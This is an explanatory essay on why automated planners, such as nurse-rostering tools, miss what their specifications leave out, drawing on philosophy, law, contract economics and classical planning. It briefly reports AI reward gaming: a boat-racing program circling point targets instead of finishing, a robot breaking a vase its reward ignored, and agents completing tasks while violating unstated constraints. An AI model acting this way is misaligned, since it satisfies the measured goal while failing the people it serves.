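# Human judgement and automated planning: decisions that cannot be specified in advance

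## What kind of judgement cannot be specified in advance?

An automated planner is a program that takes a goal and a set of limits and searches for the sequence of actions, or the allocation of people and equipment, that best meets the goal. Airlines use planners to match crews to flights, and hospitals use them to roster nurses. A planner's specification is everything that people write down for it before it runs: the goals, constraints, permitted actions and measure of success. A long-standing argument holds that planners do badly when something happens that nobody foresaw, when people have expectations they never voiced, or when somebody must answer for the result, and that people should stay involved in such decisions.

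Suppose a hospital uses a program to schedule a pool of nurses who move between wards. The program puts a nurse on nights on a medical ward where the nurse's father is dying. The schedule satisfies every constraint because the nurse has the right certificates and enough rest, has worked fewer nights than anyone else that month, and has filed no request.

A head nurse reading the schedule would notice the name, call the nurse, and probably move the shift. This is judgement, which means deciding a particular case when no rule stated beforehand settles it. The hospital could add a rule about relatives, but next month the patient might be a former husband, or a man who once assaulted the nurse. Rostering a ward is an open-ended situation, where nobody can list all the relevant facts, options or aims beforehand.

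The nurse is invented, but planners like this exist and work well. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) reports that a scheduling tool in Toronto's municipal care homes finished most schedules within 15 minutes, while the old process could take tens of hours over two weeks. The tool's schedules always met every stated requirement, unlike some of the hand-made ones.

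*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a Japanese hospital with about 760 nurses. It has ten hard constraints, which a schedule must normally meet, and nine soft ones, which add a penalty when a schedule breaks them. These cover matters such as rest days, staffing levels and which novices should work beside which mentors. None refers to who the patients are. A nurse can ask to avoid a shift, and the program treats the request as a hard constraint, so the invented nurse could have avoided the shift by filing one. But the father may have come in only the night before, or the nurse may have preferred not to tell an employer.

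### Three reasons for a gap

Some decisions cannot be specified in advance because nobody thought of the case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give machines with the contracts they write with each other. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop. The paper compares this with a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a program for points, and the program learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race.

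The remedy for an unforeseen case is to collect more data and revise the rules. After Yamanashi's nurses complained about early schedules, the developers added a constraint that puts weekly rest days next to requested leave, and another that spreads the workload evenly. A hospital could likewise check each roster against its list of admissions. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) identify rare events and privacy as limits on this remedy. Both apply to the case of the dying father, because few nurses will ever be in that position and a list of admissions is confidential.

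In other cases somebody knows what matters but cannot put it fully into words. This is usually called tacit knowledge. The Yamanashi developers began by showing head nurses a standard list of constraints and asking for corrections. This brought out what the nurses could state, but much of the rest emerged only when the head nurse of the obstetrics and gynaecology ward looked at finished schedules and pointed to whatever seemed unacceptable or unnatural. The developers repeated this every four weeks for about a year, and they still call their model "inherently incomplete". So they also built an editor in which a head nurse can lock some shifts, clear others and run the search again.

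When knowledge is tacit, a program can try to learn it from examples, because people who cannot state a rule can still show what they would do. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) is one attempt to have a program learn scheduling from human experts. It also describes a complication from 2009, when De Grano, Medeiros and Eitel let nurses bid for shifts. Each nurse's preferences changed with those of the others, so the researchers had to run the process in rounds instead of collecting preferences once.

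Some judgements concern matters on which people disagree, such as whether a roster is fair. For *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, Holton, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 688 nurses and midwives and 27 managers at three public health services in Victoria, Australia, then held focus groups and workshops. Many in the focus groups thought that colleagues with young children got their way too often. One nurse objected: "I might not have kids, but I still have family I want to see". The sharpest disagreement was over redeployment, which means moving someone to a different area, often at the start of a shift. On a scale where 100 is totally fair, the 14 unit managers rated their own practice 72.5, while the nurses and midwives rated it 34.6.

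No amount of data can settle whether a parent should come before a colleague without children. Learning from examples could make things worse, because a program trained on the managers' past redeployments would reproduce the practice that staff rate as unfair. Such a dispute needs a decision procedure that the people bound by the result accept as legitimate. In Victoria, the researchers ran workshops in which 91 nurses and midwives worked on draft principles. The participants proposed guaranteeing everyone a share of granted requests, and using planners for nights and redeployment so that the burden would stop falling on the same people. Contract drafters do something similar when they deliberately leave a term open for a judge or arbitrator to fill in later.

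All three gaps can occur in one roster. Nobody foresaw the situation with the father. The head nurse may also have sensed for a week that this nurse was close to breaking, without being able to explain why. And if the nurse comes off the shift, somebody else must cover it, and the ward may not agree on who.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list other causes of gaps in contracts. Drafting takes effort, so people leave out cases they could have covered, and a party may choose not to reveal something. These gaps matter in practice, but somebody could have filled them in advance.

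"Cannot be specified in advance" therefore means something different for each kind of gap. Nobody can list every unforeseen case, though any single one is easy to write down once it has happened. The amount of tacit knowledge that programs cannot capture shrinks as they get better at learning from examples. A disputed priority is often easy to specify. The rule "Parents choose first" takes one line of code, but there may be nobody on the ward with the right to make that rule.

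A flat ban on nursing near one's family would help some nurses and wrong others, even though it looks humane, because some would want that shift. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Experience of Double-Duty Nurse Caregivers*, which covers nurses who also look after relatives, one participant called the position "a blessing and a curse" because the nurse knows which questions to ask but can never stop being a nurse. Au and Stephens (2022), in *I Am Not Just a Nurse*, interviewed 27 nurses at a Malaysian public hospital and found that duties at home and at work sometimes conflicted painfully and sometimes fitted together well. The way to find out which nurses the ban would help is to ask them.

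### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the case for keeping people in such decisions runs as follows.

1. Automated planners optimise what their specification states.
2. Some decisions turn on something that the specification leaves out.
3. People can supply what is missing.
4. Therefore people should take part in those decisions.

A classical planner such as the one at Yamanashi optimises what is specified almost by definition. Whether the same is true of agents, meaning language models that plan and act through software tools to carry out a request, is an empirical question, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing might fill in what the request leaves out. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests this by making parts of a task ambiguous or removing them. When constraints were ambiguous or missing, agents' task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance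 with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. When goals were unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. A missing constraint therefore tends to be harder to notice than a missing goal, because the agent can still finish the job and the result can look fine.

The claim that some decisions depend on unstated matters is also empirical, and the Yamanashi record supports it for rosters. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends it to language models, arguing that their real uses are too varied for anyone to define the right reward in every case. But the claim also includes a value judgement. Saying that the decision about the nurse depends on the father implies that the father ought to count. A hospital administrator with three wards short of staff might accept every fact and still give the father little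 weight.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can supply what is missing. They can do so only if the person who sees the schedule knows about the father, notices the name among dozens, has a few minutes to act and has permission to change the result. In a large hospital at two in the morning, any of these conditions may not be met.

Agrawal and colleagues make the point exact in a small economic model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action worth S and a risky one, worth R in good conditions and r in bad ones, where R > S > r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and without further information the safe action is better. A machine reveals the true conditions with probability e. Judgement, in the model, is the ability to notice something that the stated payoffs omit. With probability ρ/2 the risky action carries a hidden cost Δ, large enough that the safe action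 would have been the better choice, and the person spots such a cost with probability λ. The person's alertness then adds this much to the expected payoff:

e × ½ × ρ/2 × λ × (S − R + Δ)

The factors, from left to right, correspond to the machine giving a prediction, conditions being good, a hidden cost existing and the person seeing it. The bracket is what the person saves by switching to the safe action. The whole expression grows with e because better prediction leads to more risky choices, and so to more occasions when it is useful to have someone looking for the hidden cost. Spotting hidden *opportunities* becomes less valuable as prediction improves, because in this model it changes the decision only when the machine gives no prediction.

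The model gives the argument some support, because the father on the ward is a hidden cost, but it also limits the argument. When a person has many kinds of decision to watch and watches each less well as the number grows, it is best to leave some wholly to the machine, including some that the person would have decided better. Overrides also become training data, so the machine may learn to predict a judgement that people exercise often enough. And the model assumes that human judgement is accurate, which the economists acknowledge is generous. A follow-up paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), finds that better cognitive tools always increase the value of the ability to recognise openings for starting or improving a process, but do not necessarily increase the value of knowing which action to take in a given state.

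The three premises alone do not justify the "should" in the conclusion, which needs one of two further premises. The first is that the aim is better decisions and that the person's corrections will outweigh the person's own mistakes. Most people share that aim, but whether the corrections outweigh the mistakes has to be tested by experiment. The second is that certain decisions call for someone who can explain them and take the blame, whether or not that person decides more accurately. Accuracy figures cannot refute this second argument, because it does not depend on people being more accurate. Defenders of human judgement often fail to keep the two arguments separate.

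### Two meanings of complementarity

People who expect a person and a machine to make better decisions together often call the two "complementary", a word with a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, it means that people and machines are good at different things. The psychologist Paul Fitts listed such differences in 1951. A sceptical column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, gives the modern version, in which machines bring speed and accuracy while people bring context, judgement and accountability.

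In the strict sense, complementarity is measurable. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as the case where a human-AI team makes a smaller error than either the person or the AI makes alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this synergy and distinguishes it from augmentation, where the person with the machine need only do better than the person alone.

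Different strengths do not guarantee a better team, as an invented example from the ward shows. Suppose that of 100 shifts, the planner gets 90 right and the head nurse alone gets 80. The head nurse is right about 5 of the planner's 10 mistakes, and wrong about 15 shifts that the planner had right. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would score 95. But the head nurse sees only that the two answers differ, and has to decide which to trust. Exactly one of them is right on 20 shifts. If the head nurse picks correctly on 10 of those, the total is 85, which is better than the head nurse alone but worse than the planner alone, so there is augmentation without complementarity. To beat the planner, the head nurse must pick correctly on more than 15 of the 20.

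Real figures follow the same pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether a plan of action is unsafe. Panels of three people were right on 62.5 per cent and one leading model on 65.3 per cent. Some of their errors were on different questions, so choosing the correct source whenever either was right would have given 78.0 per cent. The researchers then tested whether a program could make that choice, using 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and pairing. Even when the best rule for each combination was picked afterwards, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

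The missing knowledge is which party errs in which cases. Suppose each party's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the weaker party in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. The exception is that one party can safely overrule the other when it is certain, and 95 per cent sure is not enough. A head nurse who has just helped the father into bed is certain of that fact, but a feeling that the roster looks wrong falls short of certainty.

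Strict complementarity, where a person and a planning system together do better than either alone, can also be measured only when the right answers are known. There is a right answer to where a nurse's father is, but the ward has none for whether a colleague without children should take the shift instead, so nobody can count errors on that question or show that the combination made fewer.

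## Why do written rules run out?

The hospital could try to settle cases like that of the nurse's dying father with a rule that no nurse works on a ward where a close relative is a patient. Someone would then have to decide whether the rule covers a stepfather, an aunt who raised the nurse, or a father on the next ward, which has the same night staff. The hospital could define "close relative" and "ward", but each definition could raise further questions, perhaps without end.

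Philosophers, lawyers and economists have given six well-known reasons to think that written rules will run out. Some of these arguments, if they succeed, show that nobody could write a complete specification. Others show only that writing one would take more effort than it is worth. The difference matters for automated planning because computers make detailed rules easier to apply, but that does not help if a complete specification is impossible.

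### A rule for applying the rule

Immanuel Kant, in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), gave the shortest argument.

1. A rule is general, so anyone who uses it has to tell whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. Instructions for telling which cases fall under a rule would be another rule.
3. That rule is general too, so somebody has to tell whether the case falls under it.
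4. However many rules one adds, somebody still has to apply the last one without a further rule.

Kant used "judgement" for the ability in step 1. In this sense, even an easy case that the stated rules settle takes judgement. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot be taught it. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them, for lack of talent or of training on examples. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, but also that they seldom fit a rule exactly and get people used to treating rules as formulas.

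The regress shows that no set of rules can fully determine how it is applied, so something other than a rule has to take the last step. It does not show that a person has to take it. A planner that enforces "no more than five nights a month" counts the nights without consulting a second rule about how to apply the first, because engineers built it so that the count produces the result. People also stop the regress without another rule, as when they simply see that the man in the bed is the nurse's father.

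The regress affects a planner's data. Kant exempted mathematics from the difficulty, and a planner works inside a mathematical model where every nurse is already classed as certified or not, rested or not. But a person or another program had to classify them first. If a clerk enters "next of kin: none" for a man who has not spoken to his daughter in years, the clerk has made a decision that will later seem to be the planner's.

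### Conduct that holds "for the most part"

Aristotle held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) used this remark to argue against the common view that a kind person knows universal principles and deduces each decision from a principle and a fact. On this view, a head nurse believes that nobody should have to nurse a dying parent, learns that a dying patient is the father of a nurse on the shift, and deduces that the nurse should come off the shift.

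The picture works only if somebody could write the principles down, and McDowell denies that anyone could. However thoughtfully someone drafted the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong to them, even though they had not changed their mind about anything. A nurse wanting to be with the father that night would be one such case.

McDowell argues that a person can be reliably kind without following a formula, even one that nobody can state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is carrying on in the same way. Everything the person wrote up to 1000 fits both this continuation and the usual one, and so does the explanation "I'm adding 2 each time". We are rightly confident that ordinary people will not continue with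 1004. But the only evidence for a hidden formula in their heads is their behaviour so far, so the formula adds nothing to our confidence, which rests on people sharing a sense of what is similar to what. He concludes that if consistency in arithmetic can rest on this shared sense, so can consistency in kindness.

McDowell explains virtuous choice through perception instead of a formula. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend has noticed several facts, and the friend's trouble stands out as the one to act on. No ranking of concerns fixed in advance would suit every predicament, though one could explain this choice. A virtuous person also does not always weigh one reason against another. When courage calls for facing a danger, McDowell says, the risk is "silenced", meaning that on that occasion it does not count as a reason to run away at all.

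Automated planners usually handle competing aims by adding up penalties for broken soft constraints, so enough small breaches can outweigh a large one. The same breach gets the same penalty wherever it occurs. A programmer could switch a penalty off in certain circumstances, but would have to state those circumstances.

McDowell concludes that a complete code of good conduct is impossible, but his support for this is weaker than Kant's. Wittgenstein's example removes an objection but does not prove that a moral outlook has no formula. For that, McDowell relies mainly on readers finding such a formula implausible. Some philosophers reply that the conclusion depends on McDowell's own conception of virtue, and that one could codify virtue as principles that each state a reason which other reasons may outweigh. Such a code would help someone writing a planner's specification by listing the relevant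 reasons, but the reasons would still need weighing in each case.

### No vehicles in the park

The best-known example of a rule running out comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule against taking vehicles into a public park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explains that general words are useful because they have plain cases on which everyone agrees, but new cases arise that share only some features with the plain ones. As Kant's regress would lead one to expect, guidelines for interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, since they consist of general words too. Somebody therefore has to decide the unclear cases.

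Hart called this feature of rules "open texture", a term that comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that Waismann thought people cannot fully define most of the concepts they use to describe the world.

Hart also gave a reason that does not depend on vague words. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, so their aims are partly unformed. Until someone turns up with an electric toy car, the people who wrote the park rule have not decided whether children's pleasure is worth some loss of quiet. When they decide the case, they make their aim more definite. Hart thought that rules could settle everything in advance only in a world with a finite number of features, all of them known. A planner's model is such a world, and its mismatch with the real one gives rise to what planning researchers call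 the frame and qualification problems.

Hart's argument leaves open whether a complete rule is possible. A legislature could pick a few features of the plain case, declare them decisive and so settle every future case. Hart objects that this would settle the cases "in the dark". Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, therefore reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument about how officials should apply rules, not a claim about the nature of language. On this reading a complete rule is possible, but nobody can know beforehand that all its answers will be acceptable. Automated planners are complete in the same way. The program that rosters the nurse has an answer for every shift, so nobody gets a warning when the specification stops being a good guide.

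Lon Fuller thought Hart had given too much weight to plain cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagines local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park, while neighbours who think the memorial ugly cite the rule against vehicles. He also imagines a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train is asleep sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, yet the law was plainly aimed at people like the man with the blanket. In Fuller's view, people apply a rule to easy cases without thinking because they already see its purpose. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the rule protects quiet or safety.

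Schauer, in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), points out that the truck challenges the supposedly clear core of the rule, not its blurred edge. A reviewer of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reports that most legal theorists seem to side with Hart. The reviewer also took Hart's side, but switched to Fuller's after reading Schauer's article.

The dispute bears on planning because the nurse's roster resembles Fuller's truck more than Hart's toy car. The specification contained no vague terms. The nurse had the right certificates and enough rest in the ordinary sense of those words, and the result was still wrong, so clearer definitions would not have helped.

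Interpreting every rule by its purpose would not complete a specification either. A silent electric cart does no harm if the park rule is meant to protect quiet, but it may do harm if the rule is meant to protect walkers. Writing the purpose down adds another general sentence, and somebody will have to decide what it covers.

Hart thought rules suit some fields much better than others. A rule against killing works because few circumstances change how people regard a killing, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to state. Precautions against accidents are harder to specify because what people lose by taking them varies. Drivers lose almost nothing by stopping to look and listen, unless they are taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. The law therefore requires "reasonable care" and leaves courts to decide what that means in each case. By Hart's test, a minimum rest period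 between shifts is a good rule, and a ban on nurses caring for their own relatives is a poor one.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe the arrangement of features we recognised.

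In 2014 the economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers take over.

1. To automate a task in the traditional way, a programmer has to write down every step.
2. The programmer can write down only what somebody is able to state.
3. Nobody can fully state how people do many ordinary tasks.
4. Computers therefore take over the tasks that people can spell out, and people keep the rest.

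This fits what happened to employment. Computers replaced much of the routine office and factory work in the middle of the pay scale. Meanwhile, the number of jobs grew both in well-paid work that requires problem-solving and persuasion and in low-paid work that requires adapting to a situation or dealing with others in person.

Polanyi's observation shows that asking experts is a poor way to find a formula for their decisions. The developers at Yamanashi discovered this when the head nurse could find faults in finished schedules but could not list them beforehand. Specification may still be possible, because there may be a formula that no practitioner can state.

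The weak point in Autor's argument is step 1, because writing rules by hand is no longer the only way to automate a task. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned much of its strategy from large numbers of past games, and no player could have written that strategy down. A machine can also get the same result as a person by working differently. Polanyi's paradox therefore limits programs that people write by hand much more than programs that learn.

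### The price of a rule

Lawyers call "55 miles an hour" a rule because it fixes the answer in advance, and "a reasonable speed" a standard because it leaves the answer to each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by cost. A legislature that writes a rule works out the right speed once, before anyone drives, while under a standard drivers and courts have to work it out repeatedly. Rules therefore cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the better choice depends on how often cases arise.

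Invented figures show how this works. Suppose that a hospital wants a policy on requests to change wards for family reasons. A detailed rule takes 75 hours of staff time to draft and discuss, and a quarter of an hour to apply to each request. A standard, such as "managers grant reasonable requests", takes 5 hours to write. But each request then takes 2 hours, because the nurse and the manager have to talk it through. For *n* requests, the costs in hours are:

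Rule: 75 + 0.25*n*

Standard: 5 + 2*n*

The two are equal when 1.75*n* = 70, which gives 40 requests.

| Requests while the policy lasts | Cost of the rule (hours) | Cost of the standard (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.25 | 15 |
| 40 | 85 | 85 |
| 400 | 175 | 805 |

A high volume of requests favours a rule only if the cases are similar enough to keep the time spent correcting its mistakes low. Suppose that the rule gives a bad answer to one request in 20, that each bad answer takes 10 hours to put right, and that managers applying the standard make no such mistakes. This adds half an hour to the average time per request under the rule, and the break-even point rises to 56 requests. If each bad answer takes 40 hours to put right, the rule takes an average of 2.25 hours a request against 2 for the standard, so it never saves time overall, however many requests come in.

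Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be, since a rule can be intricate and a standard can be crude. People who complain that rules cover too much or too little are often complaining about short rules, and a few more clauses might fix the problem.

This analysis shows that some cases are not worth specifying, not that they are impossible to specify. Which cases these are will change with technology. An automated planner can quickly check a roster against hundreds of clauses, which favours long rules. But if a program could apply the hospital's standard well in 15 minutes, spending another 70 hours drafting a rule would be pointless.

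### Who decides when the contract is silent

Economists who study contracts start from an ideal called the complete contingent contract, which fixes what each party gets for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short of it for three reasons. Some gaps would cost too much to fill. Others are impossible to fill because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, some of what matters is visible to both parties but cannot be verified by a court, so a contract cannot enforce it. A hospital, for example, cannot usefully pay an agency by how gentle its nurses are. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then.

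The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore (1988), like Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) before them, took the gaps in contracts as given and asked who should make the decisions that a contract does not cover. In their theory the owner of an asset should, because ownership includes the right to decide how the asset is used wherever the contract does not specify it. Each party also makes decisions that no contract can cover, and their joint profit is highest when the asset belongs to the party whose decisions of this kind affect it more. For example, a software firm might build a rostering tool for a hospital under a contract that cannot list every change the tool will need. The firm should own the code if the tool's value depends mostly on the firm's efforts to improve it, and the hospital should own it if the value depends mostly on the work that head nurses put into adapting it to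 their wards.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply research on incomplete contracts to AI objectives. Many AI systems learn by maximising a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation. It resembles a contract that pays for some things and omits others. Mistakes in reward functions are, in their words, "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them as contract drafters plan for gaps.

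"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes as its main example a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After its training, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A human worker paid only to carry boxes would walk round it, because human contracts have implied terms as well as written ones, and a worker who breaks a vase expects to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

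The designer could add a penalty for breaking things or disturbing the room. But the boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, in which case the vase hardly matters. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would slow their recovery. Because norms differ so much between communities and situations, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing them all into the machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that an AI system will need to be able to predict what the people around it would condemn and count that against an action. They propose this as a direction for research and do not test it.

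Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on teaching pupils to think creatively. A fixed salary can then work better, even though the scores are easy to measure. Similarly, in planning, adding another precise target can make a specification worse if it draws effort away from something that nobody can measure.

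### Learning without a written rule

These arguments are mostly about what people can write down, and the main reply is that a machine may not need written rules. A program that has seen enough requests, along with the managers' decisions on them, can learn to apply the standard "grant reasonable requests" much as a new manager does. Kant's and McDowell's own views support this reply. Kant thought that examples and practice train judgement. McDowell notes that a pupil who sees a few instances, with some talk about why each was right, can go on to new ones without further advice. If people get past the limits of written rules by learning from cases, machines may be able to do so too.

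The reply defeats any argument that goes straight from Kant or Polanyi to the conclusion that people must always make such decisions. It also makes McDowell's thesis harder to use against machines. A trained neural network is itself a finite procedure. If "uncodifiable" means that no finite procedure could match a good person's decisions, a network that matched them would refute the thesis. If it means only that nobody could express those decisions as principles for others to apply mechanically, the network would not refute the thesis, but the thesis would not imply any limit on machines.

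Examples leave open which of their details matter. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his right hand, moved slowly, or put the hat under the seat. He gets it right because he already knows a good deal about churches and what adults care about.

A program faces the same difficulty. Suppose that over the years a head nurse has moved twelve nurses off wards where a relative was a patient, and the relative was a parent every time. The record fits both "move relatives" and "move sons and daughters", but these policies give different answers when the patient is the nurse's wife. More examples narrow the possibilities. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing may also have learned enough of people's sense of similarity to choose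 as they would, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

Examples help less when nobody has yet formed an aim. Data on past visitors to the park cannot show what the town wants done about electric toy cars if the town has never considered them. A program will still give an answer by extending the pattern of earlier decisions, and so it makes the choice that Hart left to an official.

In a dispute, past decisions show what the people in charge did, which may not be what they should have done. Hart illustrates this with a game that has an official scorer. Players who state the score are applying the scoring rule as best they can, not predicting what the scorer will announce. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the ruling stands, but it is a mistake. A program trained only on the scorer's rulings would learn to predict the scorer, mistakes included. Training a program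 on redeployments like those that nurses in Victoria thought unfair has the same problem.

Hart and McDowell disagree about what happens when people cannot settle such a dispute by argument. Hart thinks there is no single correct answer to questions such as what counts as a fair price for an industry to charge, only a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. McDowell thinks someone who ends up saying "But don't you see?" may be seeing something real that the other person misses, even though no argument can prove it.

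If Hart is right, these questions have no correct answers, so a machine cannot be more accurate than people, and what matters is who has the right to choose. If McDowell is right, a machine might in principle find correct answers that people miss. But the people who lost the argument could not check that its answer was correct, because the arguments for it would not compel them to accept it. They would still have reason to care who made the decision and whether they could challenge it.

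None of this shows that people decide new or disputed cases better than machines. A head nurse also draws on past cases, probably fewer than a program does. But the nurse may also know more about the particular case and have the authority to decide it.

Hart describes two ways the law provides that authority. A legislature can set a vague standard, such as a "fair rate", and have an agency turn it into rules after hearing the parties at an inquiry. Or it can leave people to strike a reasonable balance themselves and have a court correct them afterwards. Where courts treat their decisions as precedents, each one makes the standard more definite. Once a court has ruled on the electric toy car, a program can apply the ruling to the next such car.

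## How does an automated planner work, and what happens outside its model?

An automated planner needs every question about its task settled before it starts, just as a court's ruling settles the case of the electric toy car. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the planner uses the answers.

### A delivery worked by hand

A hospital van stands at a garage. A box of insulin is at the pharmacy, and a clinic needs it. Roads join all three places. To give this problem to a classical planner, somebody writes down four things:

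- **The facts that can be true or false.** The van is at the garage, the pharmacy or the clinic. The box is at one of those places or in the van. That makes seven facts.
- **The initial state.** The van is at the garage and the box is at the pharmacy.
- **The goal.** The box is at the clinic.
- **The action model.** This lists the possible actions, with the conditions each needs and the effects each has.

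| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Van at X | Van at Y | Van at X |
| Load at X | Van at X, box at X | Box in van | Box at X |
| Unload at X | Van at X, box in van | Box at X | Box in van |

This way of writing actions comes from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. The simplest search tries every possible action, then every sequence of two actions, and so on.

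1. The van can drive to the pharmacy or to the clinic. It cannot load, because the box is not at the garage.
2. At the pharmacy, the van can load the box. Every other move leads to a situation the search has already reached.
3. With the box aboard, the van can drive to the garage or to the clinic.
4. At the clinic, the van can unload, which meets the goal.

The plan is to drive to the pharmacy, load, drive to the clinic and unload. The search had already covered everything three actions can achieve, so no shorter plan exists.

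This problem has only 12 possible situations. With ten boxes it would have about 3 million, and with twenty boxes more than 3 trillion. Modern planners therefore estimate how far each situation is from the goal and explore the promising ones first. They can get an estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false.

### Minimising a cost

The plan with the fewest actions may not be the best one, so many planners minimise a cost function instead. This is a formula that gives every plan a number. When some constraints are soft, a common form is:

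total cost = sum of action costs + sum of penalties for broken soft constraints

Suppose the van can reach the clinic in 12 minutes by a street with a school on it, or in 20 minutes by the ring road. The hospital would rather keep its vans away from the school, so the planner adds a penalty to the travel time for the school street. If the penalty is 5 minutes, the total is 17 and the planner chooses the school street. If the penalty is 10, the total is 22 and it chooses the ring road. Whoever sets the penalty is deciding how many extra minutes of driving are worth accepting to keep a van away from the school.

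An optimiser can often prove that its answer is the best possible without examining every candidate. There are about 10³⁵ ways to share fifty deliveries among five vans. If the optimiser has found a schedule that takes 300 minutes, and can show that every schedule giving the first delivery to the first van takes at least 310, it can discard all of those schedules at once, a fifth of the total.

Planners do well on such problems because the specification determines whether a plan is valid and how it compares with other valid plans. The program can check millions of candidates against the same lists without missing a constraint. On a Space Shuttle flight in August 1997, an automated planner scheduled the work of three instruments that observed the sun. Compared with writing the command sequences by hand, it cut the effort of commanding the mission by 80 per cent and made 40 per cent better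 use of the instruments.

### Three things the lists leave out

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. It arises when somebody writes a planning problem in ordinary logic. The rule "if the van drives to the pharmacy, the van is at the pharmacy" does not imply that the box stays where it was. Whoever writes the problem has to add that driving an empty van does not move a box on a shelf, that loading a box does not move the van, and so on. The delivery problem has 12 particular actions (six drives, three loads and three unloads), and each changes two of the seven facts, so it needs 24 statements about what changes and 60 about what does not. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, it would need almost 100,000 statements about what does not change, if each action still changed only two facts.

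The action table above avoids this by the convention that anything an action does not mention stays the same. Logicians later found formulas with the same effect, so the frame problem is largely solved for a planner with complete lists. Philosophers use the name for the wider problem of how anyone tells what a piece of news affects. If the van's driver hears that the clinic has lost its electricity, they may realise that its refrigerator is off and the insulin will spoil. The convention about unchanged facts does not help a planner make that connection.

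The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs. McCarthy's 1980 paper on a method called circumscription gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to use, and people can still think of others, such as that nobody has chained the boat to the bank. In the delivery problem, the table requires only that the van is in the right place before it is driven, and does not mention fuel, a driver or a passable road.

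The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. On a hot day the inside of the van warms up, and heat ruins insulin. The planner's four actions would still put the box at the clinic and meet the stated goal, but the insulin would be useless. An effect missing from the model can be worse than a missing condition, because every step still succeeds, whereas a missing condition usually stops the plan and somebody finds out.

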